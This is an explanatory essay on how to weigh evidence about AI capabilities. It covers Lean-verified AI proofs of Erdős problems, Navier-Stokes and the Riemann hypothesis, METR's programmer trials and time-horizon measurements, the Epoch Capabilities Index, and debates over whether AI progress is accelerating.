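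The less dramatic evidence is more favourable to developers. Epoch AI found that developers' reported scores on GPQA Diamond match independent runs, and Chan, although he criticised press releases, thought in 2024 that specific statements about benchmark scores were almost always correct. But GPQA Diamond is unusually simple to run, and Chan was judging whether the numbers were accurate, not whether they reflected the claimed ability. To measure how often reported scores mislead, someone would have to pick scores at random, from obscure models as well as famous ones, and repeat the tests with new problems.

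## When one success or one failure settles a question

Benchmark scores are averages, and a doubter can always ask how the average came about. Some claims about AI don't need an average. If someone asserts that no AI can prove an open conjecture, one proof by an AI refutes the assertion, however many other conjectures have defeated it. People often confuse three claims of this kind:

- no AI can do X;
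- an AI has done X;
- AI does X reliably.

One verified success refutes the first and proves the second. It reveals little about the third, because an unreliable system will also succeed if somebody lets it try often enough. Suppose a system solves a certain type of problem once in ten tries, and each try is independent of the others. The probability of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

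A system that succeeds on one try in ten has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries, and a system that succeeds on nine in ten is almost certain to. If a reader hears only that a system succeeded at some point in 20 tries, the likelihood ratio between the good system and the poor one is therefore 1/0.88, or about 1.1. If the developer tried only once, the ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9, so the reader needs to know the number of attempts to judge reliability.

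One success is enough to show that an AI has done X, but proving high reliability takes many attempts. A system that fails 1% of the time has just under a 5% chance of succeeding 299 times in a row, so ruling out that failure rate at the usual 95% level takes about 300 consecutive successes.

Reliability matters less when people can easily recognise a success. If answers can be checked dependably, a system that succeeds once in ten tries is still useful, because 44 tries give it a 99% chance of at least one success and the check rejects the failures. Bookkeeping software that gets one month in ten right is nearly useless, because an accountant would have to redo the books to find the correct month. Mathematical results can be checked dependably, so mathematics is an unusually clear test of what AI has done.

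### What a proof checked in Lean establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The author writes a formal statement of the theorem and then a proof. A small part of the software, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, like any software, but that versions of the kernel exist in several programming languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug.

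*Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by noze, describes several ways a proof can fall short even though Lean's kernel accepts it. The proof may rely on an added axiom, which assumes something instead of proving it, or it may contain a gap marked "sorry", a placeholder that Lean lets through. Simple commands reveal both. It is harder to check whether the formal statement means the same as the conjecture in the title, because a person has to judge that. For example, any claim about all numbers that are both even and odd is true because no such numbers exist, so the kernel would accept a proof of it.

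Extra kernels don't help with that problem, because they all check the same statement and would all miss a mistranslation. A Lean file also doesn't record who had the ideas or how many attempts failed.

### From Erdős problems to the Riemann hypothesis

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than 1,000 problems. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten that were still open. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025), which dates the claim to an OpenAI paper of 20 November, reports that the model had found overlooked solutions on the web and reproduced them. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI later said the point was how such tools help researchers find and connect existing knowledge.

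The claim of discovery was false, although a search that finds forgotten solutions is useful. Exposing the error required someone who knew the literature, because the proof checker Lean tests only whether a proof is valid, and a copied proof is as valid as a new one.

The company Harmonic announced that its model Aristotle had solved Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. Aristotle took about six hours, and a proof checker accepted the result. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the Erdős problems website, was impressed but pointed out that the problem has two versions and Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao traced the confusion to Erdős himself, who described the problem in three papers and left out an important condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from a known result. Experts had overlooked this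 for years, so Aristotle did find something new. But the announcement misled people because the proof, though correct, did not solve the problem Erdős had probably meant.

OpenAI made a much larger claim on 8 September 2026. It announced that an unreleased system had proved that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit, under the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians had asked for about 90 years whether this can happen, and the question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. About 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours, and another model took 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*.

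The first reports disagreed about what there was to check. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) links to a written proof and to the Lean code, so outsiders can run the check themselves. Stan's *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (2026), which has the same date, criticises OpenAI for announcing the result on a call with reporters.

Anyone judging a claimed proof also has to check exactly what was proved. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements as a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem. Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, known as C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, and Mint's account of the solution mentions such a force. If the proof depends on that force, it meets the institute's conditions without showing that a fluid left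 to itself can break down. Someone who mainly wants to know whether that can happen could accept the proof and still consider the question open.

OpenAI has checked the proof in Lean and published it, but no independent expert had verified it at the time of the announcement. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that by 21 November many people considered the proof credible, though it had no formal recognition.

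On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, counted among them solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems, with an average of about three hours of computing per problem. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many of the manuscripts and warned in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026) that the others could contain errors. More than a month later, in *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*, Engadget still expected confirmation to take some time.

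A reader can be confident of a result that has a Lean proof if its statement was translated correctly, but an expert needs to read any result without a Lean proof. Even if a tenth of the 722 manuscripts were wrong, about 650 would remain, and one new result is enough to refute the claim that AI can't do original mathematics.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, another Millennium Prize Problem, dates from 1859. The zeta function encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, and the hypothesis states that all its non-trivial zeros lie on a single line. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean.

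The communities behind Lean and Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, certified the proof the next day. They ran Lean's official kernel and several independent checkers (Mint, *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof. The communities also worked from an inert export of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code.

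Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own check. All 175,187 modules compiled, and the five main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Sutherland also told Bloomberg he had seen at least three other verifications by professional mathematicians.

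The checkers also used two comparison tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly the statement that Mathlib calls RiemannHypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll had published this formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 16 months before the proof, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the task easier. To confirm that it correctly translates the hypothesis, a mathematician needs to read only the statement and the definitions behind it, which are a tiny part of the code.

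Alpöge's proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, but only for a family called Dirichlet L-functions. Broader versions remain open.

Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that people claim to have proved the hypothesis every year and almost all of them are wrong. A very low prior is therefore reasonable, but the checks can outweigh it. To use invented figures, suppose that one such claim in 1,000 is correct and that a wrong proof would survive all of these checks, including the check of the statement, once in 100,000 times. The likelihood ratio is then about 100,000, and the posterior odds are about 100 to 1, a credence of 99%. Engadget reports that James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, told The New York Times he was "98 or 99 percent certain" of the proof.

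On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions, one of about 300,000 lines and one of about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo finished checking the compact one a day later and found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He has also drafted a 265-page explanation for human readers, which still lacks readable proofs of several intermediate results. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* adds that no mathematician had read the shortened proof in full. So mathematicians are very confident that the hypothesis is true, but they don't yet fully understand why.

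Techno-Science also reports that Alpöge was joking when he said the written proof was more than 250,000 pages long, a figure that several news outlets repeated. The joke doesn't affect the Lean code, which anyone can check without trusting him.

The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, but this is hardly evidence against the proof. The institute's rules require a solution to be published, at least two years to pass after publication, and mathematicians to generally accept it, so the problem would still have been listed as unsolved that week whether the proof was right or wrong.

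### How much was the AI's work

The November proof shows that a mathematician and an AI together have proved the Riemann hypothesis, unless an error has escaped every check. Alpöge does not claim that an AI did so alone. He wrote that he had steered the research towards a promising approach and that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. His own account is the main evidence for how they divided the work. Many mathematicians see the proof as an example of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover together what neither could alone, according to Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*.

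The AI's share is clearer for the shortened versions. ITHome reports that Claude wrote all of the code and documentation, while Sernau and his colleagues gave directions and suggestions. But that was an easier task, because Claude started from a working proof.

OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof seems to have involved less human help, but people dispute where the ideas came from. OpenAI intensified its effort after hearing that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, were close to a solution. OpenAI acknowledges that the two were first to solve a related problem about the Euler equations. According to ETV Bharat, Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge had been following with the help of Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Others accuse OpenAI of using unpublished research that mathematicians had shared with its AI tools, which OpenAI strongly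 denies. If the accusation were true, the proof would be just as valid, but it would be much weaker evidence that AI can find such a route unaided. Quanta Magazine credited AI in the headline of *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but credited mathematicians at OpenAI in the summary below it.

A similar dispute followed an announcement in biology. On 23 September, Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system, as Reuters reported. A group in Copenhagen replied that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). These statements affect what the case shows about Claude, though neither casts doubt on the enzymes. Finding something in public data is harder than finding it with four years of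 another group's work at hand. A fair test would give the same task to a model that had never received the group's findings.

The Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt has tried to make such disputes easier to settle. His December 2025 paper credits GPT-5 with solving an open problem without human help, labels every paragraph as written by a person or by an AI, and links to the prompts and conversations. The Decoder's *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help* objects that the labels can't capture everything, because a person still writes the prompt and selects the output. The linked conversations are still far better evidence of who did what than a person's memory would be.

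Failed attempts are the least documented part of all these cases. If OpenAI's model solved 90 problems after trying all of the top 500, its success rate was 18%, but if it tried only 150, the rate was 60%. Either rate would be extraordinary for problems that professional mathematicians had failed to solve, but they imply different odds for the model's next attempt. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic said in August that it was working on the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and did not expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Claude had evidently not succeeded by then, and nobody has published how many approaches it tried before or after.

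Someone can accept these successes without accepting the boldest predictions about AI. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Williams (2026) accepts the Riemann proof and calls it possibly the most important advance in mathematics in a century, but he remains sceptical that superintelligence will arrive and transform the world within a few years. His "responsible" sceptic accepts what AI can already do and disputes only how fast and how far it will advance.

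### The developers who worked more slowly

Negative results about AI deserve the same treatment. The most cited example is a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems (Becker, Rush et al., *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks from their own projects, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. METR randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. For those tasks, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

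The programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 39% longer. Before they began, they expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had shortened it by 20%.

The trial is much stronger evidence than an anecdote because tasks were assigned at random, so the programmers could not save the hard ones for AI. It refuted the claim that AI tools speed up every kind of programmer. It also showed that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds up or slows down their own work, which weakens the evidence from the many surveys in which programmers report saving a lot of time.

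But the trial could not show that AI slows programmers in general. The participants knew their projects extremely well, so AI had less to contribute, and the projects had high standards that AI-written code often failed to meet. The trial also used tools from early 2025, so it could not show anything directly about later ones. "AI slows down programmers" is a claim about reliability, like "AI does X reliably", and one study of 16 people can't settle it for all programmers and all models.

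In August 2025, METR began a larger trial with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, which it reported on in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). In the first trial, tasks had taken about 19% longer with AI. Ten programmers from that trial took part again, and their tasks now took about 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the 47 new participants, tasks took about 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

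Both new intervals include zero effect, so the figures alone don't prove a speed-up. However, METR believes the figures understate the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to join for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people.

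A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for five and makes no difference to the others. The true saving is 25%. If the programmer withholds three of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the trial measures a saving of only 14%.

METR concluded that AI probably helped programmers more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data could not show by how much, and it began changing the study's design. METR no longer considers the 19% result current, so that result doesn't establish how AI affects programmers today. The 18% result doesn't prove the opposite either, because its interval is too wide.

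### GPT-5 as a supposed plateau

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation, and many people were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Cal Newport, a computer scientist, published *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* (2025) in The New Yorker. Many commentators concluded that progress had plateaued.

A disappointing launch is some evidence of a plateau, but not much. Suppose a launch had a 90% chance of disappointing people if progress had stopped and, because expectations were so high, a 45% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is 2, so a reader who had given the plateau a 20% chance would raise that to 33%. GPT-5's launch did refute the prediction that the model would feel like a leap to nearly everyone.

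Even GPT-5 was on the existing trend when measured. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its time horizon at a 50% success rate was 214 minutes, compared with 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released less than six months earlier. A doubling every three months would produce about the same increase. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and Epoch AI's combined index of many benchmarks also kept rising. Williams, writing in November 2026, gives the doubling time since 2024 as three to four months.

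Frequent releases probably contributed to the misreading. OpenAI had released several models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o3 in April 2025, so users compared GPT-5 with a model that was four months old. Each step looked small, although together they made a large change. The claim of a plateau was about a series of models, so only later models could confirm or refute it. Within 13 months, OpenAI had announced its Navier-Stokes proof.

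### What one viral mistake shows

In 2024, many people posted screenshots of chatbots that counted two r's in the word "strawberry". Such mistakes spread quickly because they are funny and anyone can recognise them. One such mistake refutes the claim that the system never gets simple questions wrong, but it is almost no evidence of how often the system gets them wrong.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 million simple questions a day. If it gets one in a million wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day, and if it gets one in ten wrong, it makes 10 million. Somebody will post a screenshot of a mistake in either case, so the screenshot is barely evidence of which error rate is right. Selecting the best runs inflates developers' scores, and the public creates the opposite bias by selecting the worst. But if a reader chooses a simple question in advance and asks it once, a wrong answer is 100,000 times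 as likely from the chatbot with the higher error rate.

Someone who doubts a chatbot because of one mistake can test it on similar questions. If it answers 50 of them correctly, a failure rate above about 6% is unlikely. If it fails most of them, the mistake was not an accident. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" was not an accident, since people could reproduce the error with several models and other words. The error also had a known cause, which is that language models process text in chunks that usually contain several letters, so they don't receive the spelling directly.

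Even a reproducible mistake is evidence mainly about the task where it occurs, because an AI's abilities aren't correlated the way a person's are. How much a rare mistake matters depends on the harm it does. An employer can tolerate an assistant that miscounts letters once a month, but not one that deletes the customer database once a year, even if it does everything else perfectly.

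## What the measured trends show, and what is disputed about them

One proof or one silly mistake can't show how fast AI is improving. Measuring that requires placing many models on one scale, which is difficult because most benchmarks saturate within a few years, and scores on their replacements aren't comparable with the old ones. Two measures are designed to solve this problem. METR, which ran the trials with programmers, estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task that the model can complete. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

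### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first times skilled people on the tasks in its collection, most of which involve software. In the original version, from March 2025, the tasks ranged from single steps that take a person one second to research problems that occupy an expert for eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*. METR then has a model attempt the tasks and scores the results automatically. Finally, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it fits a logistic curve that predicts the model's probability of success from the time a person needs. If h is the time horizon and t is the human time, the curve has this form:

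probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is 50%. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and METR estimates it together with h. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 65% of six-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks. Its success rate should reach 80% when tasks are about 2.4 hours long. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found a similar gap, with 80% horizons about a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

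A time horizon of 12 hours does not mean that the model works for 12 hours, since it may finish in minutes, or that it could replace an employee for a day and a half. METR (2026) points out in a note on the measure's limits that the test tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months require collaboration. None of the tasks involves going back and forth with a person.

### How the ECI combines benchmarks

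The ECI does not require human completion times because it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the scores of the models tested on it. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) assume that every model has a single capability C and that every benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α.

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The researchers estimate GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 should score 23% and GPT-5 should score 88%. If the difficulty were 3 instead, they should score 1.5% and 26%.

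In practice, only the scores are known, and a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that fit them best. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so about four fifths of the possible combinations were missing. The method can still compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, if other models' scores connect the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary. The paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense language understanding, while the published index uses larger numbers.

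A single capability score hides a model's strengths and weaknesses. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. But the score predicts METR's time horizons quite well, accounting for 85% of the variation in their logarithm.

### The series so far

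The table shows METR's estimates for some leading models. The first three are rounded figures from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes |
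| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about one work week |

The figure for Astra comes from a new set of tasks. By May 2026, METR considered any result above 16 hours unreliable, because its collection had too few tasks that the best models failed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new measurements on 20 November, and its full title includes the warning that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The estimate of a work week reached the public partly through a report in The Information, which Faisal (2026) summarises in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

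Estimates of the growth rate have changed more than once. METR's original paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which makes them 3.3 times as long each year. METR noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that only six data points supported this. In January 2026, METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. With these tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 and 89 days since 2024. Faisal gives the November figure as 3.6 months, or about 110 days.

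The acceleration, once based on six data points, has therefore held up, although the latest rate is slower than the January estimate. Time horizons would become 17 times as long in a year at the January rate of one doubling every 89 days, and ten times as long at the latest rate of one doubling every 3.6 months.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reaches a similar conclusion about the direction but a more cautious one about the rate. Three of its four measures, including the ECI and METR's time horizon, gave strong evidence that progress since 2023 has been faster than a single straight line would predict. The best fit used separate lines for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and for other models. In that fit, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted each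 measure nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

The ECI now rises by about 14 points a year. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* mentions a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's figure. The two measures are not independent, though, because the rule comes from models that METR had tested, and both rely on well-defined tasks with correlated results.

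### What one new point does to a trend

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice that of the previous leader, released just two months earlier. Lee thinks this jump did a lot to create the impression that progress was accelerating. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and David Rein of METR told readers, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

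Suppose a reader wanted to know whether time horizons were doubling every 207 days, roughly the original seven-month rate, or every 89 days. Claude Opus 4.5 had come out 73 days before Opus 4.6, with a time horizon of 320 minutes. The two trends predict these values for Opus 4.6:

slower trend: 320 × 2^(73/207) ≈ 409 minutes

faster trend: 320 × 2^(73/89) ≈ 565 minutes

METR measured about 719 minutes, which is above both predictions but closer to the second. To compare the trends, the reader can treat the measurement error as normal on a logarithmic scale. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is

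ln(66 / 5.3) / 3.92 ≈ 0.64

The measurement is ln(719/409)/0.64, or 0.88 standard deviations, above the slower prediction and 0.37 above the faster one. The likelihood ratio is therefore

e^((0.88² − 0.37²) / 2) ≈ 1.4

The most dramatic point on the chart is very weak evidence for the faster trend. It should move a reader who began undecided only from 50% to 58%.

METR also corrected its method between the two figures, in March 2026, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. Opus 4.5's 320-minute estimate predates the correction. If the correction lowered that estimate by the full 20%, the likelihood ratio rises to about 1.6, but uncertainty about Opus 4.5's true horizon moves the ratio back towards 1.

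A more precise measurement would have helped a lot. If METR's interval had run from about 9 to 16 hours, the same estimate would have favoured the faster trend by about 150 to 1. Waiting also helps, because the two predictions move further apart. By the release of GPT-6 Astra, 283 days after Opus 4.5, the slower trend predicts about 14 hours and the faster one about 48. An estimate of 40 hours for Astra, a work week, favours the faster trend by nearly 4 to 1, even if it is as uncertain as the estimate for Opus 4.6.

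Fitting a line through many models helps most of all. The standard error of the line's slope is

s / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

where s is the error of one measurement, tᵢ is the release date of model i and t̄ is the average date. With only two models 73 days apart and an error of 0.64 for each, the difference between the two growth rates is about a third of a standard error. With 13 models spread evenly over two years, each measured just as badly, the difference is nearly six standard errors. A doubter can dismiss every single point on such a chart as too noisy and still have to accept the slope.

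This calculation assumes that the errors are independent, but they are not entirely so, because METR gives all models the same tasks. Some shared errors don't affect the slope, though. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* criticises METR for timing a small and biased sample of people. If those people took twice as long as better-chosen ones would have, all the time horizons are twice as long as they should be, but the doubling time is correct. Errors that grow over time are a bigger problem for a trend. For example, developers may be getting better at preparing their models for this kind of test.

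### Whether preparation for tests explains the trend

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tests whether developers train their models to do well on the benchmarks they publicise. If they do, the models should do better on those benchmarks than on others. The comparison accounts for differences in difficulty because the fitted curves predict what a model of a given capability should score on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues did not find a clear advantage for publicised benchmarks.

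This makes one kind of gaming less likely. Suppose preparation added 0.2 units of capability, but only on publicised benchmarks. On the invented benchmark with a slope of 3, that would raise scores by up to 15 percentage points, which should be visible across enough models. A gain of one or two points could easily be too small to distinguish from noise.

The test can't detect preparation that raises all scores equally. If a developer trains on tasks that resemble benchmarks in general, the model gains on publicised and unpublicised benchmarks alike. The fit then gives the model a higher capability estimate, which matches all its scores. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gain 0.55 units a year, so an exaggeration of 0.2 units would amount to more than four months of progress. Publicity is also an imperfect sign of preparation, because a developer may train for a benchmark, get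 a poor score and leave it out of the announcement.

*How to game the METR plot* raises a more radical objection, that METR's steady trend is almost a tautology, because the logistic curve will keep any new model on the line if it solves one additional task, and developers are actively working on that kind of task. A few long tasks can indeed strongly influence the estimate for the best models. But the logistic curve contains no dates. If new models had solved no more tasks than old ones, their horizons would have stayed flat, and if the improvements had taken twice as long, the doubling time would have been twice as long. The fit therefore can't produce the growth, though developers' efforts to do well on such tasks may explain part of it.

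### Scores and useful work

Even an accurate trend in scores may not reflect a trend in useful ability. METR has acknowledged since its original paper that its tasks differ from ordinary work. They are scored automatically and involve no other agents, and few of them penalize mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource. Models also did much worse on the messier tasks.

The November update tested judgment more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed these tests and said the results did not surprise him, according to Newsroom America. The usual training methods reward a model for answers that a computer can check, so progress in coding may not carry over to choosing a research direction.

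Naam argues that AI agents' time horizons on research tasks are far shorter than those derived from the ECI. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their own agents complete research tasks of different lengths. From these data, Naam estimates that agents reach 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the reported OpenAI figure to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. Time horizons derived from the ECI are still 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI one, and Naam adds that the gap is widening. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania uses Naam's chart to reject forecasts that extrapolate METR's trend or the ECI.

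OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate varied widely by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Naam's pessimism and these gains are compatible. Applying METR's curve to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, and treating each group as if all its tasks had the middle length, gives the following rough time horizons:

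| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents became much better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. Two groups of tasks are too few to fit a precise curve, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data, but the pattern has appeared before. On METR's older tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 set a record of 4 hours and 49 minutes at 50% success, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as earlier models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The 80% horizon, or an even stricter one, matters more to someone who wants to delegate work without checking it.

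One good reply to Naam is that METR and the companies measure task length differently. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast. Naam accepts this but argues that it can't explain a gap of 33 or 41 times. It could still reduce the gap to three or four times, which is only six or seven months of growth at METR's latest rate.

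Another reply is that OpenAI's staff may have changed what they delegate as the agents improved, which OpenAI itself warns about, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Suppose agents once completed 50% of routine tasks and none of the difficult ones, and now complete 80% and 20%. If difficult tasks have gone from 20% to 60% of the total, overall success has risen only from 40% to 44%, which hides most of the improvement. The data could also overstate the improvement, if researchers have learned which tasks agents do well and now delegate mainly those.

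Agents can also be useful without finishing a task alone. OpenAI asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. Agents may also do better than their measured time horizons suggest on very well-specified projects. Ajeya Cotra of METR gives examples including web browsers and compilers in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*.

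These replies weaken Naam's claim about the size of the gap more than his main point that real work lags behind the charts. METR's own data support the main point. In one experiment, six models tried to speed up the training of a small language model in a public competition, starting from a solution that volunteers had already improved many times. METR calculated each model's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which the model and a person achieve the same improvement. People needed about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The models' expenditure horizons were between $0 and $3,300, and the two best models gained about 1% and 1.5%, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. The experiment measured a result that people in the field wanted, which few benchmarks do, but it did not include the newest models.

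There is therefore much less good evidence about growth in useful ability than about growth in scores. OpenAI has several months of data from one company, and METR's second trial with programmers could not show how much the benefit of AI had grown. Useful ability is very probably growing, but nobody has measured it well enough to say whether it is growing as fast as scores.

### Anthropic's pace

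On 5 November, METR published a report on whether progress inside Anthropic has accelerated. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). They had access to internal test scores, training data and staff. Their main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges that the pace has roughly doubled, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the report at length (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development).

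According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of these models between July and October.

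The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the scores differently, and Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers this the strongest objection. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Without that jump, progress has been only about 1.4 times as fast as before. This figure lies outside METR's 95% interval, but the interval covers uncertainty within METR's way of fitting the trend, not the choice between a faster trend and a jump. METR tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and found in nearly all cases that progress sped up by a factor of about two.

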